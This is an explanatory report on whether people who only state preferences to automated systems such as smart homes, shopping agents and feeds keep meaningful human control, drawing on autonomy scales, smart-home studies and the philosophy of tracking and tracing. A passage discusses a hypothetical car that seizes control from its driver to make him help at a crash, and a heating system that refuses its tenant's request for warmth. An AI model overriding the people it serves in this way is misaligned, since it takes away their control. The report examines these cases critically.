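# Meaningful human control over automated environments where people only state their preferences

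## What does it mean to act only by stating preferences?

An automated environment is a digital or physical setting in which a system chooses and carries out most of what happens to the people in it. Some of these environments still wait for a person to press a button or approve a purchase. In others, people only say what they would like, and the system chooses the actions and performs them. Examples include a feed that takes requests in words, an AI agent that shops and bargains for its user, and a home that sets its own heating. People disagree about whether someone in that position controls anything. On one view, getting what you asked for because you asked for it is control, and often better control than doing everything by hand. On the other, stating a wish that something else interprets and carries out is closer to making a request than to exercising control.

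The shift from operating machines directly to telling them what we want began well before AI. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes how autopilots and fly-by-wire turned direct operators into people who adjust parameters, set boundaries and leave the execution to the machine. The parameters can now be less precise. A pilot enters an altitude in feet, while someone talking to a language model can ask it to make the room cozy.

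Suppose a landlord installs a system that heats a tenant's flat, orders her food and picks the news she sees at breakfast. She never sets a thermostat, fills a shopping basket or chooses a newspaper. When she moves in, the system asks what she wants, and she says "comfortable, cheap, healthy". She can repeat or change her answer whenever she likes, but she does nothing else. Parts of such a system are already on sale. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations* that Google's voice assistant for the home now understands a much broader range of spoken requests and takes several kinds in one sentence. The article's example is still a command to turn off a light, whereas the tenant only states preferences.

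### Where the tenant stands

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways to measure how autonomous an AI agent is: by how well it performs tasks, by its role, or by the user's role. The user's role is the useful measure for the tenant, since she wants to know what is left for her to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five user roles. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback, preferences and general direction, but may be unable to take over or edit the result. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or reaches a consequential act. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. Such scales go back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote operation of undersea vehicles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification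 Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts organisations' in-house agents by risk, has adopted the five roles.

The flat needs slightly different rungs, ordered by how much the person's own words or acts pin down.

| What the tenant does | Example | Who picks the act | Nearest role in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operates | She turns the radiator valve herself | She does | Operator |
| Approves each act | No groceries ship until she agrees to the basket | The system proposes, she settles | Operator |
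| Gives instructions | "19 degrees from six o'clock" | She does; the system executes | Operator or collaborator |
| States preferences | "Comfortable, cheap, healthy" | The system | Consultant or observer |
| Has preferences inferred | She says nothing; the system watches what she eats | The system, which also supplies the preference | Observer |

Approving each act ranks low here, although the approver ranks high in the scale published by Feng and colleagues. The rankings differ because their approver signs off only on exceptions, whereas a tenant who approves every basket makes the final decision on each one.

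The fourth row is awkward because the same three words fit two roles, and which one she has depends on what the system does with anything she says later. If the system tells her in January that the bill is running high, asks whether she would accept 18 degrees at night, and follows her answer, she is a consultant. If she spoke once on moving day and has since been able only to read a log, she is an observer who made a request first.

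The system's ability doesn't determine this either. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A system that could run the flat unaided could still ask before each order, and if it doesn't, somebody chose that. The choice can be reasonable. Feng and colleagues point to material so complex that a user's intervention makes the result worse, and the tenant may have better things to do than approve grocery orders. Asking her more questions would not necessarily give her more control, since people who have stopped paying attention approve things without looking.

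### From the sentence to the radiator

Six steps lie between her statement and a warm room: asking, interpreting, generating options, selecting, acting, and learning from the response. *Sasha* (King, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes how a comparable system works, including who decides what at each step. A language model ran a test home from requests such as "make it cozy", and seven people were invited to try it. The models are now old, so Sasha's mistakes are poor evidence of what a current assistant would get wrong, but its division of labour is less dated.

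A system's designers decide which preferences people can state. In *It is too Hot* (Alan, Shann and colleagues, 2016), 30 British households each used one of three experimental thermostats for four weeks. Energy prices changed every half hour, and each household kept whatever it did not spend of a £100 budget. The manual version had four sliders, on which people set how warm they wanted the house at each price level. The researchers had tied the sliders to a straight line, so moving one moved the others, and one woman said her household would rather have "made our own decisions on these". She had only touched the first slider, so she had not discovered that she could also change the slope. But because the settings had to stay on a straight line, no household could ask for 20 degrees at every price except the highest. The tenant does not have that limit because she answers in her own words,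 but the system's designers still decide when it asks her again.

*Interpreting* turns the words into something a device can do. One participant in the Sasha study asked for a cooler tone from the reading lamp and got deep blue. When she said this was too cool, the lamp turned deep red, then pink after another correction. In another scenario, she said she was heading out and asked for everything to be off. Sasha left the cleaning robot on, and she worried about a malfunction. When a different participant said he was leaving for work, Sasha switched the robot on, and he was pleased. King and colleagues place requests on a spectrum from the well specified ("turn on the kitchen light at 8am") to the completely under-specified ("help me wake up"). "Comfortable, cheap, healthy" is at the under-specified end. The tenant hasn't said whether "cheap" refers to this week's bill or the year's, so the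 system has to decide.

At the step of *generating options*, much depends on people the tenant may never meet. Sasha worked from a file that listed the home's rooms, devices and settings. The model checked whether anything on the list was relevant to the request, narrowed the list to the relevant devices, and then made a plan. It relied on the devices' names, so two identical smart plugs could serve different requests if one was labelled as the humidifier's and the other as the guitar amplifier's. In a simulated home where only the lights could be controlled, an earlier prototype answered "help me lower my power bill" by turning off the lights in rooms without recent movement. Raters liked this plan, and it was a good one given the list, but the list didn't include a cheaper tariff. The tenant's system may likewise be limited to two grocers and nine news outlets, and she can't tell what was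 missing because she sees only what arrives.

*Selecting* is where "comfortable" and "cheap" collide. Suppose the system scores each plan $a$ by

$$U(a) = w_c\,c(a) + w_p\,p(a) + w_h\,h(a)$$

where $c$, $p$ and $h$ measure comfort, cheapness and health, and the $w$'s are weights. A warm plan scores 0.9 for comfort and 0.4 for cheapness; a frugal plan scores 0.6 and 0.8; the two are equally healthy. With all weights at 1, and health left out because it is equal, the frugal plan wins by 1.4 to 1.3. Double the weight on comfort and the warm plan wins by 2.2 to 2.0. Her statement is the same in both cases. She named the three terms, and something other than her statement supplied the exchange rate between them. People do sometimes hand over this step knowingly: one of Sasha's users couldn't decide between coffee and tea, told it to pick, and got coffee. The tenant may not know that there was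 anything to pick.

In the test home, *acting* came before review. Sasha changed the devices, then described what it had done and invited criticism. Nobody makes a decision at the acting step, so a person can first object only after the plan has run. That order is harmless for a lamp but less so for a food delivery. When one participant said that a friend had been sick in the kitchen, Sasha turned up the light and sent the cleaning robot. The participant admired Sasha for connecting the sickness with cleaning, but pointed out that such a robot would only spread the mess.

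The system then learns from her objection, a step the thermostat study illustrates better. One of its designs treated every press of the plus or minus button as noisy evidence of what the household wanted at the current price, so people might press several times to move the setting half a degree (one woman counted four). Another kept the new temperature for an hour, then returned to the learned one. Both designs also had a "boost" button, which turned the heating on for an hour without affecting what the system learned. Households could thus use one button for a one-off choice and others to revise a standing preference. But the algorithm learned only from the price and the chosen temperature, not from the weather, showers or cooking, which also mattered to participants. One woman came home to an overheated house and concluded that the thermostat had inferred she liked it warm at that price.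 Some others wrongly believed it was learning what time of day they changed the setting.

Even so, the 26 households that Alan and colleagues interviewed mostly felt in control, and all were happy for the thermostat to respond to prices on their behalf, though one man said this was on condition that it stayed easy to override. So people can delegate without feeling that they have lost control. But that feeling is weak evidence of control when people plainly misunderstand what the machine is learning. Good results aren't enough to show control either. Jensen, Kjeldskov and Skov followed eight households whose heat pumps shifted their consumption to cheaper hours. The shifting saved between 6.8% and 16.9% on price, but the study still found a conflict between the system's design and how the householders actually dealt with their heating.

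### A preference is not yet a choice

The boost button illustrates the difference between a preference, a choice and an instruction, which people often blur in ordinary speech. A *preference* is a ranking. The tenant can prefer being warm to being cold even while she sleeps. A *choice* is the act of picking one of the options she has. An *instruction* specifies what someone else is to do, which makes failure easy to spot. If she asks for 19 degrees and the thermometer reads 16, the system has failed, but if she asks for "comfortable", people could disagree about whether it has.

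Stating a preference also differs from giving *consent*, which permits another party to do something that would otherwise wrong the person consenting. A person may consent to a plumber's visit that she would much prefer to avoid, and she may prefer healthy food without having permitted anyone to send her medical records to a grocer. Treating a brief statement of preference as consent to whatever serves it would assume permission for many things she never agreed to.

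### What she says, what she does, what she would want

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system might be aligned with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. It does not separately list *stated preferences*, which are what people tell a system they want in words, settings or ratings. These are roughly similar to instructions and expressed intentions, and the objections to both apply. A system that follows the words too literally can give people what they asked for but not what they wanted, as happened to King Midas when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. For example, a system told to make a flat as cheap as possible to run might turn off the heating in January. Following the intention behind the words requires an understanding of language, custom and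 the particular person that the words do not contain, and the intention may itself be misinformed or harmful.

A *revealed preference* is what the system infers from behaviour. Suppose the tenant asks for healthy food, but leaves the lentils in the fridge and finishes the crisps. Gabriel grants that relying on behaviour has advantages, since the data are at hand and the system can react at once without asking. But any observed behaviour is optimal under many different goals. The tenant may love crisps, she may be too tired to cook after a late shift, or the lentils may have been bad. Her record also covers only situations she has met, so the system can learn little from it about what she would want in an emergency. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment, since they may be underspecified, misinformed,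 harmful or adaptive (formed to fit what is available). Most of these problems apply to stated preferences too, since a tenant who asks for "cheap" may also be misinformed.

This makes it appealing to serve the tenant's *informed preferences* instead, meaning what she would want with better information and more reflection. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) points out that preferences rest on a person's current understanding of the options, and the tenant's is limited because she never sees the plans the system discards. But nobody can observe an informed preference, so someone has to infer it by applying a corrective filter to what she says and does. Gabriel adds that a person with full information and good reasoning can still want things that hurt themselves or others. *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?* (Kuilman, Nyholm and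 colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off in which an assistant that serves idealised preferences may become harder for its user to understand, while one that sticks to her exact preferences may miss changes in them or keep her in a poor routine.

The system can deliver lentils because she said "healthy", crisps because she eats them, or something low in salt because she would want it if she knew her blood pressure. Each delivery satisfies a preference of hers in some sense, but only the first is based on a preference she stated.

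### Three questions about control

We can test whether a person's statement settles the outcome by changing the statement, holding everything else fixed and seeing whether the flat changes. If she drops "cheap" and the thermostat setting stays the same, the word had no effect, even if the temperature is pleasant. The case is less clear when her words exclude some plans and the scoring rule chooses among the rest using weights she did not set. It is an open question how much of the outcome a person must settle to count as controlling it.

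*Is the preference her own?* After two winters at 18 degrees, she may sincerely call 18 degrees comfortable. After a year of news that the system picked, she may ask for more of the same. The system has not acted against her stated preferences in either case, and her statement may fully pass the first test even though the system helped shape the preference behind it.

*Who can change the system itself?* *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) separates the authority to carry out, break down or start a task from the authority to modify the collaboration. The distinction was made for software projects, but it also fits the flat well. The tenant can ask for cheaper food, but she cannot add a grocer, change the weights, or give herself back the approval of orders. The landlord and the vendor perhaps can. Kuilman and colleagues meet the same difficulty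 with personal assistants. They take meaningful human control to require that the system answers to human reasons and that others can fairly hold someone responsible for what it does. Somebody has to set the limits on what the assistant may do, and they ask who that should be. If the landlord sets them, the flat may be largely under human control while the tenant has very little control herself.

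## What makes human control meaningful?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, called for an obligation in international law to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) wrote that meaningful control must be more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instructions. The phrase spread, but people often dropped the part about individual attacks. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that readers could then take it to mean control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. States have agreed that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but according to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over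 Weapons Systems*, their consensus goes no further.

Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* lists five elements that Roff and Moyes considered essential to such control: predictable and reliable technology, transparent systems, accurate information for users, a chance for people to intervene in time, and mechanisms for accountability. The tenant whose automated flat follows her stated preferences, "comfortable, cheap, healthy", may well have reliable technology, but she has very little accurate information about it.

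### Why a human in the loop is too little

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives several reasons why meaningful control takes more than "a human in the loop", meaning someone who takes part in the operation and can affect it. A person can influence some parts of a process but not others that matter more morally. For example, a tenant may approve every grocery basket but have no say over which shops the system searches. A person may also lack the information or options to do anything useful, as when her whole task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", a phrase the paper takes from Horowitz and Scharre. Or she may be unable to respond well under pressure, or misjudge what the machine can do.

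Meaningful control may require more than a person's presence, such as a human decision close to the event. In the weapons debate, Asaro and others insisted that an operator must decide to start each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda suggested instead that commanders can keep control without anyone deciding at the moment of attack, as long as they followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before deploying the weapon. The flat fits Roorda's account, since the tenant states their preferences on moving day and nobody has to make a decision when a cold night comes in January.

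Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that being in control does not require acting close in time or space to the effect. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a commander can follow one faithfully without understanding what the weapon will do. So they look for conditions of control that allow for distance but exclude a person who sets something in motion without understanding it.

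### Guidance control

They start from a theory of moral responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. The theory is *compatibilist*, meaning it holds that people can be responsible for their actions even if ordinary causes fully explain those actions. This is useful for thinking about machines, because a compatibilist can still hold people responsible for some decisions that machines make.

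According to Fischer and Ravizza, a person is morally responsible for an action only if she has *guidance control* over it. This requires two things of the process (they call it a mechanism) that leads to the action:

- It must be *moderately reasons-responsive*. When there are strong reasons to act differently, a person who decides in this way would recognise them and act on them in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. Someone with agoraphobia who sees a person in the street needing rescue, accepts that she ought to help, and still can't leave the house fails this condition.
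- It must be *her own*. She has to see that her decisions affect the world and that others may react morally to her because of it, and she has to base these beliefs on her evidence. Brainwashing, subliminal persuasion and strong nudging undermine ownership, even if the behaviour they produce is responsive to somebody's reasons.

A person can own a mechanism without operating every part of it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows she is relying on chance, so she can't blame the coin for the result. Likewise, the Sasha user who told the system to pick a drink was responsible for getting coffee. But the tenant may not know that her system is picking anything, which would make it difficult for her to take responsibility for what it picks.

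Fischer and Ravizza were describing what goes on inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to machines by treating an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act. They adapt each requirement to the combination of people, devices and institutions. Reasons-responsiveness becomes *tracking* and ownership becomes *tracing*, and a system must satisfy both to be under meaningful human control.

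### Tracking

A system satisfies *tracking* if it responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between the person and the effect. "Moral" is broader here than it sounds, since later work counts intentions, plans, values and norms as reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the word "tracking" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick thought that a true belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Applied to a reason $R$ and a behaviour $A$, the idea is roughly

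$$R \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow A \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg R \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow \neg A$$

where the boxed arrow means "if this were so, then that would be so". The system would do $A$ if the reason held, and it wouldn't do $A$ if the reason didn't hold.

Good results are therefore not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error on the pictures it received. It relied on the snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A heating system could fail in the same way if it had learned to warm the flat whenever it was January. The tenant would be comfortable for weeks and think the system was responding to her wish for comfort, until a mild spell arrived and the radiators stayed on.

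The earlier test of changing the tenant's statement covers only part of tracking. The system also has to respond to relevant facts in the world, and to reasons that change while the statement stays the same. If the tenant's sister comes to stay with a newborn baby, "comfortable" now calls for a warmer bedroom. The system might adjust if it can learn about the baby, because someone mentions it or because the system asks, but it would not if all it has is the tenant's three words from moving day.

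Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that how responsive a system must be depends on the context. For example, a care robot should respond more to signs of distress than a service robot in a shop should. They add that designers can improve tracking by simplifying the environment. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could run in a separate lane. Likewise, a shopping system doesn't need to account for the tenant's nut allergy if it can only buy from a shop that sells no nuts.

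### Tracing

*Tracing* requires that at least one human involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold him or her responsible for those effects. Kuilman and colleagues apply these two conditions to personal assistants.

The idea of tracing responsibility comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to count as responsible when he crashes, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving. With complex systems, someone other than the user can be responsible. For example, pilots normally defer to collision-avoidance systems in an emergency, and a pilot ought to check beforehand that the cockpit will let him do what he should. If he couldn't have discovered the fault, the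 engineers or inspectors may be responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers have a duty to make it possible for users to carry out such checks.

Tracing fails when the people who understand a system are not the people who feel responsible for what it does. Programmers may know exactly what a weapon can't do but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, describe the same problem in partly automated cars, where a manufacturer that knows the limits of its system can shift responsibility to drivers through the terms and conditions.

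The vendor's engineers may well know that the flat's system is bad at judging nutrition, but regard the food as the tenant's choice because she said "healthy". She may accept that it was her choice and assume that the system can judge what is healthy. The landlord, who installed it, may not have considered either how well it judges nutrition or who chose the food. Training the landlord or giving the tenant a way to inspect the system might fix this without anyone operating the flat by hand.

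### Control by somebody else

These conditions don't require the tenant to be the one in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say explicitly that tracking requires a system to follow human reasons but doesn't specify *whose*. A system may ignore the operator's reasons in some circumstances and still be under meaningful human control if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of a designer, a legislator or someone else in the chain. The reasons don't have to be good, either. They discuss a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. The weapon responds to her reasons and she is clearly culpable, so on their view it is under meaningful human control.

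A landlord who understands the system thoroughly, accepts responsibility for it and sets it up to keep his energy bill low could therefore have meaningful human control over the flat.

The word "relevant" limits this somewhat. In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) argue that in medicine it isn't enough to trace responsibility to just any human in the chain, because some of them, such as lawmakers, can't answer for what happens between a doctor, a patient and an AI system. They think doctors need control and patients are entitled to some too. A similar argument seems natural for a home, since few people have more at stake in a bedroom's temperature than the person sleeping there. But this is a moral argument about who ought to have control. The tracking condition can't supply it, because we have to decide whose reasons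 are relevant before we can check whether a system tracks them.

### Near and distant reasons

Even if the tenant's reasons are among the relevant ones, she never touches a control, so the account can give her meaningful control only if it is enough for the system to respond to her broad aims. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio developed the account in that direction, using cars as their example.

A driver may steer right to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order such reasons by how closely they influence what the system does. Near ("proximal") reasons are usually simple and close in time to the behaviour, while distant ("distal") reasons are more complex and work through nearer ones. Laws and social norms are more distant reasons than any driver's plans. Only this order determines whether a reason is near, so a Mars rover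 that obeys a steering command fourteen minutes late is still responding to a near reason.

| Distance | In a car | In the flat | Who typically has such reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | "Brake now" | "19 degrees now" | The user |
| Further | "Get me home safely" | "Comfortable, cheap, healthy" | The user |
| Furthest | Traffic law, the duty to help after a crash | Safety rules for heating | Government and society |

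Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The car responded very well to near reasons, because it would have stopped if the driver had braked in time. But he also intended to arrive alive, and the car couldn't act on that intention once he had stopped paying attention. A more responsive car might, for example, have slowed down and pulled over when he ignored its warnings. They conclude that more human intervention does not always mean more meaningful control. Better automation can increase control if it makes a system more responsive to the relevant reasons.

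The best argument the account offers for people who only state preferences is that a system can act on their wishes when they can't. A manual radiator valve responds perfectly to the tenant's hand, but it does nothing about her wish to be warm when the temperature drops at five in the morning and she is asleep. A system that responds to that wish can turn up the heat while she sleeps.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio themselves warn against setting the bar for control too low. They criticise an older model from traffic psychology because it might count people as being in control when they hold "very loose reins", with machines carrying out their general plans through processes those people neither understand nor control. The tenant's three words seem to fit that description. Whether she is in control must therefore depend on the rest of the account: whether the flat would have changed had her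 reasons been different, and whether somebody understands the system and answers for it.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mention that people who take a bus or a taxi carry out a plan without choosing the speed or, often, the route. Both can get a passenger to the station, but only the taxi tracks her reason for going. It would have gone elsewhere if she had named another place, which is close to what it means for a preference to be decisive, whereas the bus goes to the station whether or not she wants to go there. The tenant would similarly like to know whether her home responds to her preferences or only happens to match them.

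The scale doesn't determine which reasons a system should respond to when they conflict. As an illustration, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose a simple rule. The system should rule out any reason that conflicts with a more distant one, then respond to the nearest reason left. They imagine a driver, John, who comes across an accident and tries to drive on. His car takes away the steering and the pedals, pulls over and tells him to go and help, because the duty to rescue is more distant than his plan to go home. On their view, the car could be under meaningful human control even though John can no longer control it.

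If the tenant comes home freezing and asks for an hour of extra heat, the rule would make the system refuse, because her request is a near reason that conflicts with the more distant "cheap". This is strange, since a vague remark she made on moving day would override a clear request she made that night. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow for other policies that give more weight to near reasons and so more control to users. A home probably needs one of those, at least when the distant reason would override only the person who gave it.

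### Can a stated preference carry a reason?

So far this report has used "cheap" in place of the tenant's reasons, but it is only her preference. She might say "cheap" because she has lost her job, because she is saving for a holiday or because she hates waste. The system could behave identically in all three cases for months. If she then finds a new job, her reason disappears only in the first case. Her stated preference is enough for the system to act on for now, but it doesn't specify when the system should stop.

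Veluwenkamp (2022) sees a deeper problem in how writers on meaningful human control describe tracking. They describe it in terms of intentions and plans, which belong with motivating reasons rather than normative ones. A *motivating reason* is what someone acts on, usually a belief together with a desire. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of the action. A woman who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain has a motivating reason, but if it stays dry, she had no normative reason to take it. Veluwenkamp criticises Umbrello's proposal that a smart heating system should vary with its user's moral *reasoning*. He argues that it should vary with her *reasons* instead, because people reason badly.

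His argument draws on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, which the account came from. They wanted to explain why an addict with an irresistible craving lacks control. She acts on motivating reasons, since she wants the drug and believes it will make her high, but she can't respond to the good reasons for stopping. If tracking is plausible because it is based on this theory, it has to be about good reasons too.

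If he is right, a stated preference is at best evidence of the reasons a system should track. Suppose the tenant asks for 15 degrees at night because she believes cold air is good for her lungs, when in fact it makes her asthma worse. A system that keeps the room at 15 degrees follows her stated preference and her motivating reason, but not her normative reason.

An obvious worry is paternalism. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but Kozlovski thinks it seems wrong for the car to refuse, whereas it seems sensible for a car to refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed for a passenger who wants revenge. One way to separate the cases is to fix in advance which moral questions a system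 may consider. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningful human control*, propose this as one of four design properties. For example, a car could have a rule against driving on lawns but not be allowed to judge its passenger's destination.

In the flat, a similar distinction might be drawn between taste and fact. When the tenant says she likes strong coffee, her liking it is itself a good reason to buy it, and the system has nothing to correct. When she says that cold air helps her lungs, she could be wrong. The system can tell her so and ask again, which respects her reasons better than silently obeying and leaves her more control than silently turning up the heat. Some philosophers, known as internalists, would give her statements even more authority because they hold that normative reasons always depend on a person's motivations. Veluwenkamp notes, however, that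 many of them mean the motivations she would have under idealised conditions, rather than the ones she reports.

He also argues that tracking can't determine who is in control if reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that whatever is a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. Classical utilitarians believe this about all moral reasons. If the happiness that a warm flat would produce is a reason to heat it, it is as much the landlord's reason as the tenant's, so a system that responds to it isn't responding to the tenant's reasons in particular. Defenders of the account could reject agent-neutral reasons, or go back to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone. Veluwenkamp prefers to leave responsibility to tracing alone. This is tidy, but it has a drawback for the tenant, since a system might respond to every good reason for heating her flat and it still wouldn't follow that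 she controls it.

### When reasons leave the choice open

Even if a system had complete information about a person's reasons, those reasons might not determine what it should do. Kozlovski starts from the philosopher Joseph Raz's observation that people usually have several reasonable options, none of which is rationally required. Raz's example is a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither is better, but they aren't exactly equal. If they were, a slightly better-paid law job would settle the matter, and for most people it wouldn't. Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination* and argues that no existing way of specifying tracking deals with it.

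The weights in the earlier scoring formula raise the same problem. On Kozlovski's view, there may be no right weights for the system to find, however many questions it asks her. Comfort and cost have no common unit, and a designer who assigns one gives her values a precision they lack.

He makes the same objection to the scale of near and distant reasons, which he suspects needs a numerical score for each reason. That seems too harsh, since Mecacci and Santoni de Sio only need to rank the reasons, which doesn't require measuring them. But ranking doesn't help here anyway, because "comfortable" and "cheap" are about equally distant from the radiator.

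Kozlovski briefly describes two views in the philosophical literature about what should happen when a person's reasons don't settle which option to choose. On the first, the choice only looks unsettled because the standard for comparing the options is vague, so one chooses a more precise version of the standard, as a designer does by fixing the weights. On the second, which Ruth Chang defends, a person can create a new reason for an option by committing herself to it. Chang thinks that people shape who they are in such moments. If she is right, a system that picks for the tenant hasn't gone against any of the tenant's reasons, but it has taken away a chance for the tenant to create one.

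How much this matters depends on what is at stake. In Kozlovski's example, an AI meal planner serves a banana instead of a pear and gives the banana's creaminess as its reason. This shows that the banana was an acceptable choice, but not why the planner preferred it to the pear, and asking again wouldn't tell the user. Few people would feel they had lost control over a choice of fruit. But a system that chooses the frugal plan every time for three years has decided how the tenant lives, even if each choice was reasonable, and nobody could fairly say that the tenant chose a frugal life. Kozlovski mentions the proposal that AI systems should stay silent in undetermined cases, and replies that this could make them nearly useless if such cases are common. Asking the tenant about recurring trade-offs and leaving minor choices, such as which fruit to serve, to the system would avoid most of that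 problem.

### People whose reasons don't get in

Veluwenkamp and Kozlovski both write as though people's reasons reach the system and the difficulty is handling them. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio look at people whose reasons never reach it. Their example is NarxCare, which gives doctors and pharmacists in the United States a score for each patient's risk of opioid addiction or misuse. The company's method is partly secret, but critics report that a criminal record, a history of sexual assault or a long journey to the pharmacy can raise the score. Yet people who live in the countryside or are seriously ill travel far for ordinary reasons. In one study, 20% of the patients flagged for visiting many doctors and pharmacies had cancer. A hospital discharged one woman with endometriosis because of a high score, without letting her explain. It later turned out that her pet's medication had counted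 towards the score.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio identify three ways in which a patient's reasons get lost:

- *Objectification*: others treat her as a source of data and not as someone who knows things about her own illness.
- *Loss of capacity*: after enough dismissals she loses confidence that she has anything useful to contribute, and in time the ability to do so.
- *Self-silencing*: she could explain herself but cuts her account down to what the listener seems willing to hear.

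The evidence for these three is uneven. The first has support from the woman's story and from surveys of doctors who decline to prescribe after seeing a worrying record. For the other two, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio mostly reason from earlier work on how people react when others repeatedly disbelieve them, and they present the link to NarxCare as plausible rather than shown.

Doctors also lose some of their say. Officially the score only supports their decision, but a doctor who prescribes against a high score risks legal liability and even her licence to practise. She is in the loop and may have the right reasons for prescribing, but the law makes it safer for her to ignore those reasons.

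The tenant is better off than these patients in one respect, because her system prompts her to say what she wants. But Pozzi and Santoni de Sio warn that participation doesn't guarantee justice or control. Suppose she tells the system in October that she can't cook after late shifts, but lentils keep arriving. She explains again in November. By Christmas she just says "healthy", because that kind of answer has an effect. Anyone reading the log would think her preferences were simple and stable. She shortened her statement because the longer ones had no effect, and a test that only varies her statement would not detect this.

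Language models make this less likely than it was with sliders and scores, because people can now give their reasons in ordinary words. Somebody would still have to check whether those reasons change anything.

### One phrase, several purposes

Critics have long complained that "meaningful human control" is vague, and each of its words can mean several things. "Meaningful" may restrict who is fit to be in control (a radiologist rather than a passer-by, for software that reads X-rays) or describe the quality of the control. The "human" may be the designer, the operator, the government or the person affected. The "control" may be over the training data, the inputs, the outputs or the decision to use a machine at all. *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (Davidovic, 2025) makes the related point that humans can exert control over weapons in various ways, and that policies relying on human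 control need a careful taxonomy of them.

Defenders of the account can accept much of this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend its content to depend on context, and they acknowledge that people who agree on tracking may still disagree about which reasons count. Kozlovski thinks the loose use of "reasons" keeps the account flexible enough for very different designs. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet to different degrees, so designers can compare two heating systems without first agreeing on where control begins. These replies are fair, because a concept can be useful without precise boundaries as long as people say in each case whose control they mean and over what.

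A harder objection is that people want human control for different purposes, which call for different designs. They may want it for safety, to have someone to hold responsible, to protect human dignity, to let those affected consent or object, or to make an institution look trustworthy, for which the appearance of control might be enough. In the flat, safety may require a technician who can shut off the boiler remotely while the tenant is asleep. Responsibility requires someone at the vendor or the landlord's office who understands the system and answers for it. Consent requires that the tenant be able to question what the system does and refuse it. Even with both the technician and the responsible employee in place, the tenant could still have no way to refuse anything.

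Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that their account serves two of these purposes. Tracing is meant to identify who is to blame, but it also calls for people who are able and motivated to prevent harm, which makes systems safer. But they designed the account to avoid unreasonable risks and gaps in responsibility, and a tenant may simply want her own home to do what she wants. If a careful landlord ran it on his reasons and answered for every mistake, there would be no gap in responsibility, but the home would still be following his reasons instead of her wishes.

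## Can people be in control without making the choices?

In 1983 the economist Amartya Sen described an unconscious patient whose doctors know she would refuse one of the possible treatments. They leave it out because that is what she would want, even though they think this makes her less likely to recover. Sen thought this served her liberty well, although she couldn't make any choice herself. "To see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate," he wrote, using "control" to mean the act of choosing. Similarly, he said that police who keep the streets safe serve the liberty of someone who doesn't want to be mugged, even though she does none of the policing.

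The tenant whose flat acts on her stated preferences, "comfortable, cheap, healthy", is like this patient, except that she is awake. If Sen is right, she doesn't lose control merely because a system takes all the actions. The philosopher Philip Pettit agrees with Sen, but he sets conditions that many automated homes would probably fail to meet.

### Choosing and having a decisive preference

Sen's examples come from an argument about social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In 1970 he proved that no rule can always follow unanimous wishes and also give at least two people a small personal sphere. Critics then asked what it means for someone to be "decisive" within her own sphere. Pettit's *Capability and Freedom* (2001) sets out two possible answers. A person has *direct control* when her own act of choosing settles the outcome,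 and *indirect control* when what she would have chosen settles it, even though someone or something else acts.

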